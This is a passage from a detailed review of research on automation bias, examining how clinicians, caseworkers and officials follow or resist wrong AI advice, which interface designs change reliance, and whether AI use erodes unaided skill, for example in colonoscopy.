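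Vinas and colleagues raise a more charitable interpretation. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and here they knew nothing else about the disease, the drug or the AI, so it was sensible to defer to the label at first. Deferring is harder to defend after 60 patients, although that is a small number compared with the evidence behind most clinical guidelines. In the first experiment, neither participants' general attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this AI's reliability had a detectable effect on how they used the drug.

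Choudhury and colleagues gave even more direct feedback, telling participants after every case whether the recommendation had been right and adding or subtracting ten points. Trust fell by only about half a point over the 21 cases, and in just one of the two sets of cases. Participants could learn from the feedback that the AI was often wrong, but not whether its next recommendation would be wrong.

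### Does expertise protect people?

Expertise usually reduces the harm from wrong advice. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists were accurate more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong, although the two groups were about equally accurate when it was correct.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) includes the unaided comparison that the mammogram study lacks. Nine readers searched brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without an AI's marks. On scans where the AI had marked a false alarm, inexperienced readers saw nothing suspicious in 63% of readings without AI but in only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from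 only 30 readings, but the pattern is the same as in mammography.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), a still smaller study by Leroy, Lee and colleagues, asked clinicians to decide whether children's records indicated autism, sometimes with software that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested an answer. When the software was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time, compared with 67% for clinicians who had finished their training. The published percentages imply that trainees got none of four decisions right and the fully trained clinicians got four of six. These results are consistent with a large effect of training, but two or three different answers would have erased most of the difference.

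Specialists also follow wrong AI advice. Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the images with wrong suggestions. Experience made little difference among the dermatologists. Those with more years of practice relied on the AI slightly less, but the AI improved accuracy by about one percentage point both for those with up to five years of experience and for those with more.

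Experienced people who resist wrong advice may also resist right advice. Küper and colleagues found that more experienced dermatologists were better at keeping right answers but worse at correcting wrong ones. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on AI advice, but did not separate right advice from wrong. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024), which combined 12 studies, reports that AI assistance improved accuracy at every level of training, most for non-specialists and least for dermatologists.

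Beginners can benefit most from AI, but it can also harm them most. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) found that medical students benefited most where their own diagnoses were weakest, but didn't reliably distinguish helpful influence from harmful. A hospital that gave the tool only to experts would avoid many over-reliance errors but lose most of the benefit.

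### Time pressure

People in a hurry might follow more AI advice because they have less time to check it. Some earlier experiments found more reliance under time pressure, while others found less. Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure by adding a ten-second countdown to half of the images, both when the pathologists worked alone and when they had the AI.

Pathologists gave up a right judgement in 19 of 280 decisions with the countdown and the same number without it. But in those cases, their final estimates were further from the truth, by 27.8 percentage points on average with the countdown and 19.4 without. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more common.

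The evidence for greater severity is thin because each condition had 19 cases and the errors varied so much from case to case that a difference of eight points could easily be due to chance. The researchers treated this part of the analysis as descriptive. The finding of equal frequencies is just as uncertain, since a real difference of a few percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

The evidence on reliance in general is better because it uses nearly all the decisions. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), the pathologists' average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The scale counts any change between the two estimates, whatever caused it, so the increase is more informative than the values themselves.

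Relying more on the AI when time is short may be reasonable. Under the countdown, the pathologists' average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they worked alone, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had the AI. A countdown also imitates a busy clinic imperfectly, because the pressure there comes from the number of cases waiting, and a doctor can still spend longer on a difficult one.

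### What right advice adds

It is hard to interpret how many decisions AI advice makes worse without knowing how many it improves. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021) reports both for 50 general practitioners who diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing a fictitious AI's answer. Right advice raised the share of correct diagnoses by 13 percentage points in one set of cases and 17 in another. Wrong advice lowered it by 24 percentage points and made the doctors slightly more confident.

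Each piece of wrong advice did more harm than each piece of right advice did good, but a useful AI gives right advice far more often. The error rate at which the harm cancels out the benefit is:

Break-even error rate = gain from right advice ÷ (gain from right advice + loss from wrong advice)

With the smaller of the two gains, the AI would have made the group more accurate overall if it was wrong less than 13 ÷ (13 + 24), or about 35%, of the time. For the dermatologists, who gained three points from right advice and lost seven from wrong advice, the threshold is about 30%. The calculation assumes that people respond to advice in the same way whatever the error rate, and that all mistakes are equally harmful. Neither assumption is quite true, but the result explains how a tool can regularly mislead people and still help them on balance.

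The answer can also depend on how the researcher defines a correct decision. When the pathologists' estimates were judged by the 25% threshold, 38 changes were harmful and 29 were helpful, so the AI did slightly more harm than good. But their estimates were, on average, closer to the truth with the AI than without it. If a laboratory only needs to know whether a sample passes the threshold, the extra wrong classifications matter more than the better average.

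Under-reliance was the bigger problem for the dermatologists. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they corrected their answer only 10% of the time. They rejected helpful advice in 1,245 cases and gave up a right answer in 82. Their final accuracy was 65%, but always copying the AI would have given them 79%. They knew the AI's accuracy from the start, but may not have known that their own was only 64%.

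The scoring exaggerates how stubborn the dermatologists were. Küper and colleagues counted slider positions between 41 and 60 as wrong whatever the lesion was. If a lesion is malignant and the AI says 80, a dermatologist who moves halfway towards the advice, from 30 to 55, counts as rejecting right advice. If the AI wrongly says 20 instead, a dermatologist who moves from 65 to 58 counts as giving up a right answer, despite barely moving. But the dermatologists did make little use of the advice, since on average they moved only about a tenth of the way towards it.

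In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* (2020), other dermatologists were more willing to change their minds, switching to the AI's answer in 46% of the cases where they had been wrong and it was right. The advice came from a working image classifier rather than a simulation, which may have made it more convincing, but the two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

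Physicians can also fail to benefit from a language model that outperforms them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with others who had only conventional resources. Sánchez reports that physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. Some of the 16-point gap between the model alone and the physicians using it may reflect how they questioned the model rather than their rejection of its answers.

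### From the laboratory to the clinic

Researchers typically make the AI wrong in between a fifth and a half of cases so that they have enough wrong answers to study. A diagnostic tool in real use would need to be more reliable, and people may treat it differently. If it is wrong once in 200 cases, users will see far fewer errors, but after a long run of good advice they may be less prepared for the next error. The mammogram experiment started with a very short run of this kind, ten correct suggestions. We therefore can't predict how many patients a real product will harm simply by multiplying its error rate by the rate at which people followed wrong advice in the laboratory.

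The absence of patients could bias the results in either direction. Participants may check less carefully when a mistake only loses them ten points and puts no patient at risk. They may also check more carefully than usual because they know researchers are studying their answers, or suspect some of the advice is wrong.

In real decisions, a doctor can also examine the patient, look up the history, order another test or ask a colleague, and a second reader may catch what the first one missed. Vinas and colleagues deliberately removed all such information so that only the labels and the recoveries could influence the physicians. This made the cause of the errors clear but also took away most of the ways doctors normally discover them.

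Few studies measure what happens to patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that most measured short-term task performance. About 86% reported positive results, though the studies defined success in many different ways.

Sánchez describes an exception, a Swedish trial in which more than 100,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and an earlier analysis of the trial found that the same share of healthy women received a false alarm in both groups. The trial didn't measure how often radiologists accepted wrong suggestions. Quite possibly they did so at a high rate, as in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and still found more cancers because the AI was seldom wrong.

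## Which design changes reduce over-reliance, and at what cost in effort?

A hospital can limit the harm from wrong AI advice by buying a more accurate system or by changing how the software presents its advice. Changes to the presentation have had mixed results. In a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis found that such changes improved appropriate reliance in seven, made reliance worse in five and had no explicit effect in six.

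A fall in over-reliance doesn't prove that a design change worked, because a warning that makes people suspicious of all advice will also stop them from following correct advice. In the mammogram example, the radiologist switched to the AI's answer in 60% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 60% of those where it was wrong, and finished with 76% accuracy. If a warning cut both rates to 40%, accuracy would fall to 74%. If it cut only the rate for wrong answers to 40%, accuracy would rise to 78%, because the radiologist would be better at telling good advice from bad.

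### Explaining the advice

Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations can make people accept an AI's answer whether or not it is right, as Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) note in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. Researchers had first hoped that explanations would prevent over-reliance by helping people notice when an AI's reasons are bad. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people seldom evaluate each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

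Explanations written by language models have had similar effects. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when the predictions came with a neutral explanation, but people's accuracy did not change detectably. Highly persuasive explanations raised reliance less, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

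In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. They were right 37.0% of the time at first, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose even though the explanation did not improve accuracy. The published statistics suggest that only about 27 people took part, so a small benefit from the explanation could have gone undetected.

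*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* gives an example of people accepting more advice, whether right or wrong. Across the ways of presenting advice it tested, every 10-point increase in following right advice came with an increase of about 8.8 points in following wrong advice. Accuracy still rose by about 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 8.8 = 5.3 points, because the AI was right 75% of the time.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) proposed a cost-benefit account of when explanations help. On this account, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain from it. One simple way to write the trade-off is:

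Checking is worthwhile if: chance the advice is wrong × chance that checking reveals the error × cost of the error > effort of checking

Suppose the AI is wrong once in 20 cases, checking catches half of its errors, and each missed error adds 40 minutes to the radiologist's work later. Checking then saves an average of one minute of later work per case. A radiologist who needs three minutes to check would lose time by doing so. An explanation would make checking worthwhile if it reduced the check to 30 seconds, but not if it took three minutes to read. This fits the earlier research that *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites, in which people over-relied more on harder tasks and with more elaborate explanations.

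In medicine, the doctor does the checking, but the patient suffers most of the harm from an error. On this account, a doctor could skip a check that isn't worth the effort to them but would be well worth it to the patient. Checking also becomes less worthwhile as AI becomes more accurate, so people may be least likely to catch the errors of the most accurate systems.

Quick explanations can help overall even when they make people less critical. RSNA, the radiology society, describes a study by Yi, Huang and colleagues that compared local explanations, which concern the individual case, with global ones, which concern how the AI works in general. When the AI was right, physicians were accurate 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were accurate 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Local explanations also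 reduced the time physicians spent considering the advice.

Yi and colleagues warn that this quicker trust could lead to over-reliance. Local explanations raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 2.5 when it was wrong, so on these figures they would give better overall accuracy unless the AI was wrong more than 75% of the time. They still aren't safe, since physicians with either kind of explanation were wrong on about three-quarters of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong.

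Reasons can also affect which AI people consult. Park and colleagues showed 121 people three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. When choosing whom to ask, people most often (40% of the time) picked the adviser that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite decision. The share of choices rejecting all three advisers rose from 12% when the AI would give advice to 38% when it would act on the person's behalf. The study measured preferences about dilemmas with no agreed answer, so it doesn't show whether people would follow wrong advice.

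### Making people think before they accept

If people don't evaluate explanations by default, designers can try to make them do so with cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that interrupt a quick judgement and push the person to analyse the case. Clinicians already used checklists, diagnostic time-outs and requirements to rule out an alternative in this way before Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice.

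The 199 participants, recruited online, saw pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. In 75% of cases, a simulated AI was right about which ingredient to remove. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so an attentive person could notice that an obvious ingredient was missing from its list.

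Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's suggestion and explanation right away. The researchers also tested three forcing designs. In one, people had to click a button to see the suggestion. In another, they had to decide first and could then revise. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. The table combines the three designs, which did not differ significantly from each other, and covers the choice of which ingredient to remove. People gave the ratings on a five-point scale.

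| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I found this task difficult" | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

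Forcing reduced the following of wrong advice by 16 percentage points, but accuracy over all meals hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, which makes it possible to estimate how often people followed its right advice:

Without forcing: (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72%

With forcing: (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67%

With forcing, people therefore also followed right advice less often, though the drop was smaller than for wrong advice. This suggests they became modestly better at telling right advice from wrong, but right advice was more common, so rejecting some of it cancelled out most of the benefit. Someone who always copied the AI would have scored 75%, still better than either group. The effect also depends on the measure. When Buçinca and colleagues looked at the whole decision, including the replacement ingredient, people copied wrong advice 30% of the time without forcing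 and 26% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experiment offers mixed evidence for its well-known finding that people dislike the designs that help them most. Average ratings of difficulty, trust and willingness to use the system did not differ significantly between forcing designs and immediate explanations, though people found the forcing designs more complex. The finding rests mainly on correlations, in which people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less. They may have disliked the extra effort, or trusted the AI less because they noticed its mistakes.

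The evidence of dislike was clearer among people who enjoy demanding mental work. With forcing, their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their willingness to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44. They also followed 57% of the wrong advice instead of 77%. Among the other participants, that rate fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think hard, and could widen the gap between them and others. But in a study of this size, the difference between falls of 20 and 13 points is too small to establish that the two groups responded differently.

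A difficulty rating also doesn't measure added time. A 30-second wait per image would add 25 minutes to a session of 50 mammograms, even if no image felt harder to read. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Their experiment took about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether people would still use the wait to think after a month.

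In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions with generative AI. For each writing task, such as analysing a set of product reviews, an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging whether the draft was ready, some of the 214 participants had to identify hidden assumptions in the plan. Others had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and a third group did both.

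The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase cognitive load. Asking both questions may have been ineffective or harmful. In a separate study, 12 participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful. A company that chose between the two questions by asking its users would therefore probably have picked the less effective one.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

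Researchers often measure reliance by asking people for an answer before showing them advice, but doing so can also change how people use the advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched those of an expert panel.

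In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in front of the class but took notes and finished the work. The AI misleadingly interpreted the silence as a lack of engagement and advised the teacher to call on students at random. The experts considered silence alone weak evidence of disengagement. Six of the 12 recommendations were misleading in this way, and the other six matched the experts' answers.

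| | Advice first | Own decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was right | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 37.3% | 53.5% |
| Copied the wrong advice completely | 46.8% | 25.8% |

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice almost halved the complete copying of wrong advice and barely changed performance with right advice. This is better than a general fall in acceptance. It doesn't necessarily mean that people became better at evaluating the AI, because anyone who keeps to their own reasonable judgement will agree with right advice more often than with wrong advice. But people who decided first still used the AI's advice. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 19.5% of cases after right advice, and a right answer to a wrong one in 10.3% after wrong advice.

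This result differs from Guo and colleagues' re-analysis of re-arrest predictions, in which answering first improved how much people relied on the AI but not which advice they accepted. One possible reason is that the teaching scenarios contained evidence against the wrong advice. People who had already studied that evidence could compare it with the AI's reasoning, whereas an offender's profile may give no clue that a risk estimate is wrong.

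Whether deciding first would help at work depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Yan's experiment, it raised accuracy by 16.2 points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by 1.0 point when the advice was right, so it would raise overall accuracy if more than about 6% of the advice was wrong. But the loss on right advice is uncertain and could plausibly be as high as 12 points, in which case more than about 43% of the advice would have to be wrong.

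Yan did not measure cognitive load or felt autonomy. The group that saw the advice first spent somewhat longer on the task, but this doesn't mean that deciding first saves time, because both groups had to answer every question twice. Users of a typical tool see the advice and answer once.

About two weeks later, participants answered six new questions without AI. Those who had decided first got 47.2% right, those who had seen the advice first got 40.8%, and those who had never had AI got 45.2%. These differences could be due to chance. The follow-up included no AI advice, so it could not show whether people remained better at resisting wrong advice.

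### Comparing the advice with what people would have chosen

Most explanations give reasons for the AI's answer without addressing the answer the user had in mind. A contrastive explanation shows why the AI's answer is better than a particular alternative. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* tests a way to contrast the AI's answer with the user's likely answer without first asking users what they would choose.

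Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One of these people, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor group activities. The AI recommends Pilates. The system then produces the explanation in three steps:

1. A second model, which the researchers trained on the choices of ordinary people, predicts the wrong answer that people are most likely to give. For Natalie, this is resistance training.
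2. The system finds where the two exercises differ according to an expert's priorities, such as their effects on muscle and flexibility.
3. GPT-4 turns those differences into text. It explains that resistance training may build more muscle but Pilates does more for flexibility.

The researchers compared this with a one-sided explanation, which listed everything in favour of Pilates. Another group made their own choice first and then read why the AI's answer was better. The analysis covered 628 people. Each judged 14 cases, either with no AI or with a simulated AI that was right 71.4% of the time. They also answered five questions alone before these cases and five afterwards.

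| | Correct during the 14 cases | Followed wrong advice | Correct alone afterwards | Felt autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | About 30% | – | 32% | Higher |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% | Lower |
| Contrastive explanation | 56% | 58% | 47% | Higher |
| Own choice first, then contrastive explanation | 57% | 59% | 43% | Lower |

Contrastive explanations did not reduce over-reliance or improve discrimination, but they improved people's own skill more than one-sided explanations did. People who received them also felt as free to choose as people who had no AI. Mental demand did not differ significantly between any of the groups, so these benefits required no measurable extra effort. An evaluation that recorded only accuracy and over-reliance would have missed these benefits.

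The gain in skill is modest. The difference between 47% and 39% on a five-question test is less than half a question. Participants took the test straight after using the AI, so we don't know whether they would remember what they learned. If they did, their better skills might eventually reduce over-reliance.

The comparison didn't help people catch the AI's errors because, when the AI was wrong, the alternative on the screen was even worse. People who compared the two carefully would have picked the AI's wrong answer. A fairer test of whether a second option reduces over-reliance would use an alternative that was sometimes right.

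Deciding first did not protect people here, although it had protected the trainee teachers. The researchers suggest that an explanation aimed at a person's own answer is more persuasive than a general one. People also felt less competent and less autonomous when they decided first and then read a criticism than when they read the same kind of explanation before deciding. The effect of deciding first may therefore depend heavily on what people see next.

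### Showing the AI's record on similar cases

People can't tell from any of these designs, or from a statement of the AI's overall accuracy, which advice is likely to be wrong. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested a figure that varies from case to case.

The researchers asked 272 people to predict whether 40 individuals earned more than $80,000 a year, using details such as age, education and working hours. The AI was right on 32 of the 40. To estimate where it was likely to fail, they trained a second, simpler model on its past mistakes. This model grouped individuals with similar characteristics, and participants saw how often the AI had been right about others in the same group. Another version of the tool showed the AI's confidence in each prediction instead.

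The researchers picked the eight wrong predictions so that the group accuracy and the confidence score were both appropriately low for four of them and misleadingly high for the other four. The table compares the odds of following the AI with the odds for people who saw only its prediction.

| Shown with the prediction | Accuracy | Odds of following right advice | Odds of following wrong advice, low figure | Odds of following wrong advice, high figure |
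|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence score | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Stating the overall accuracy made people follow more correct advice, and perhaps more wrong advice too. When the two case-specific figures were accurate, people followed more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice that came with a low figure. But when the figure was misleadingly high, they followed more wrong advice than people who saw no figure.

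People who saw the record on similar cases scored only 2.5 percentage points higher than those who saw just the prediction. That is one extra correct decision in 40, and the difference could be due to chance. People without AI scored 78.0%, and those who saw either the record or a confidence score for the case did significantly better. The confidence score, which many systems already produce, worked about as well as the more elaborate record.

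In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for hospitals from what appears to be the same experiment. They recommend showing information about similar past cases and describe it as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier results, where the information made people more likely to follow the AI in those cases. It may have misled them less than a confidence score did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

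The participants were also members of the public guessing incomes, and they learned after every decision whether they had been right, which could have taught them how far to trust the figures. The groups did not differ in how well they said they understood the AI. Behzad and colleagues did not report measures of mental effort or felt autonomy. The experiment took most people about 15 minutes.

In principle, the radiologist in the mammogram example needs the AI's record on similar cases, because the AI was much less reliable in unusual cases than in familiar ones. A hospital could display the AI's record for each kind of case beside its suggestions. The hospital would first have to find out which patients had cancer, which can take years, and the 12 unusual cases in the example would be too few for a reliable figure. A software update could also make the record out of date.

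## What happens to judgement when AI tools are in daily use?

Participants in an experiment typically use an unfamiliar AI for an hour or so, on cases where a mistake harms nobody. Field studies cover people who use the same tool for months, form habits, get tired and may be held responsible for a death. But records from work, unlike experiments, usually don't show what the person would have decided without the AI or what the correct answer was. Researchers need both to calculate scores such as relative self-reliance, so they have to find substitutes, and a software fault in Pennsylvania provided an unusually good one.

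### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records on the family. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home reaches 18, the screen shows a "mandatory" flag, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

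The county later discovered that a fault had put wrong values into the calculation, often zeros in place of real entries. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff did. They analysed 11,802 referrals, leaving out calls that the law required staff to investigate.

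Staff investigated 66% of all flagged referrals, but only 57% of those wrongly flagged. They were better at resisting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the referrals that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. After visiting the families, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose scores should have been higher but only 15% of the others, which suggests that staff had picked out families who needed help.

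Staff may not have noticed that any score was wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the correct records, so they had good reasons to worry about a family whatever the score was. De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to this information helped, as did the staff's experience of making these decisions before the tool existed. They ask whether people hired later, who have always had a score, would do as well.

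The 57% is hard to interpret. A flag counts as wrong if it differs from what the model should have displayed, but the model may also be wrong about the family. The score covers only future risk, so staff could have had other good reasons to investigate. We also don't know how many of these referrals they would have investigated without a flag, because the researchers couldn't recreate the fault for calls made before the tool was introduced.

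Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated 58% of the referrals that would have deserved a flag. Afterwards they investigated 71%, a rise that De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to the tool. Yet staff investigated referrals whose displayed score was much too low about as often as those with a flag. If the displayed scores had caused the rise, the rate for referrals with low scores should have stayed near 58%. The tool's arrival may have prompted staff to study the records more carefully, or there may have been too few referrals with low scores to give a reliable rate. The study is therefore better evidence that staff resisted low scores than it is evidence of how the scores influenced them.

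### Risk scores in Spanish policing and prisons

Police in Spain depart from their risk scores much less often. They use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that the same person will attack a victim of gender violence again, and the score affects how much protection she gets. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by Eticas, reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) gives the same figure from a New York Times investigation, and adds that Spain trains its officers to overrule the system when the evidence warrants it.

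Accepting a score that is too low can be fatal. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that VioGén rated Lobna Hemid as low risk in 2022. The police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. According to the same article, the system has reduced repeat attacks overall. One case can't show whether an officer without the software would have given her a higher rating.

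Eticas concludes from the 95% that officers are leaving the decision to an algorithm. But officers might have reached many of the same ratings alone. About 85% of the women in the system have a rating that indicates little risk. If officers and the software each gave 85% of women a low rating without any regard to each other, they would still agree often:

Agreement by chance = 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5%

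Chance therefore can't explain all of the agreement. Some of the rest may come from deference, but some probably comes from shared information, since the score is based on the victim's answers to a questionnaire that the officer can also read. The rules may also hide some disagreement. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes how officers can raise the score. If they can't lower it, an officer who thinks a score is too high will appear to agree with it.

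Prisons in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Staff interview each inmate every six months and enter their findings on up to 43 risk factors. The program then rates the risk as low, medium or high, and about 100 "validators" confirm or change the rating. An official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' rating matches the program's in at least 95% of cases (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that officials disagree with the program only 3.2% of the time.

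Agudo and colleagues contrast this with RisCanvi's poor predictive record, in which only 18% of the inmates it rated as risky went on to reoffend. But a high-risk rating doesn't mean that someone will probably reoffend, so the 18% doesn't show that officials accept wrong advice four times out of five. According to an official report from 2014, the tool gave a medium or high rating to 77% of inmates who reoffended (its sensitivity) and a low rating to 57% of those who didn't (its specificity). (AlgorithmWatch describes the 77% as the share of inmates with a medium or high rating who reoffended, which would contradict the 18%.) The three figures imply that about 11% of all inmates reoffended, including about 5% of those with a low rating. Inmates with a higher rating were therefore almost four times as likely to reoffend as the others. Whether an 18% risk justifies refusing someone parole is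 a question of values, and an official could accept the rating and still think it doesn't.

It may also be reasonable to accept most of the ratings. Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the Catalan tool, writes that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If experts working alone would be stricter, they should raise the rating fairly often, so agreement of 95% or more is some indirect evidence that the rating changes some of their decisions.

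*El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026), a legal study of both systems, suggests that officials also follow scores to protect themselves. An official who contradicts the score has to justify this in a report and takes the blame if the inmate reoffends or the abuser attacks again, whereas one who follows a wrong score can blame the protocol. On this account, officials may examine a case carefully, disagree with the score and still leave it unchanged. That wouldn't be automation bias in the strict sense of using the computer as a shortcut, and training people to think more critically wouldn't fix it. The argument is plausible, but it rests on laws, audits and theories of bureaucracy rather than on observing officials, so we don't know how common this behaviour is.

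Showing the AI's rating first may also increase agreement with it. RisCanvi displays its rating, and the official then presses one button to validate it or another to modify it, without recording an independent judgement. Agudo and colleagues imitated this sequence in two experiments in which people judged defendants' guilt from witness statements with help from an AI. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy, particularly when they saw it before giving their own judgement. The 150 participants in the first experiment were members of the public whose careers weren't at stake, so this effect doesn't depend on fear of blame.

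Better outcome records wouldn't completely solve the problem of judging these decisions, because police protection may prevent the attack that a high score predicted.

### Does using AI weaken unaided skill?

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A main aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems help by marking suspicious areas on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced one in late 2021 for a trial in which it was on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used the days without AI to see whether doctors' unaided performance had changed.

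| | Three months before AI | Three months after, AI off | Three months after, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, yet their unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex changed the estimate little. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when the AI was on.

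The most serious rival explanation is that the mix of patients changed. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust for recorded differences but didn't know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients.

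The last column of the table makes this explanation more plausible. In earlier trials, AI raised the detection rate by about eight points, but here doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months before. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, both of the later rates would be lower. The data are also consistent with the reading Budzyń and colleagues prefer, in which doctors' unaided performance had declined so far that the AI only partly made up for it. If so, trials that compare AI with unaided work by the same doctors may exaggerate its benefit.

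The doctors may also have been more rushed. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study for American gastroenterologists, that the study didn't report withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the camera. If busier centres spent less time on each patient, detection could fall without any loss of skill.

A few people also had a large effect on the result. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the women's rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 26.4%. Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls. The average number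 of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

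| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
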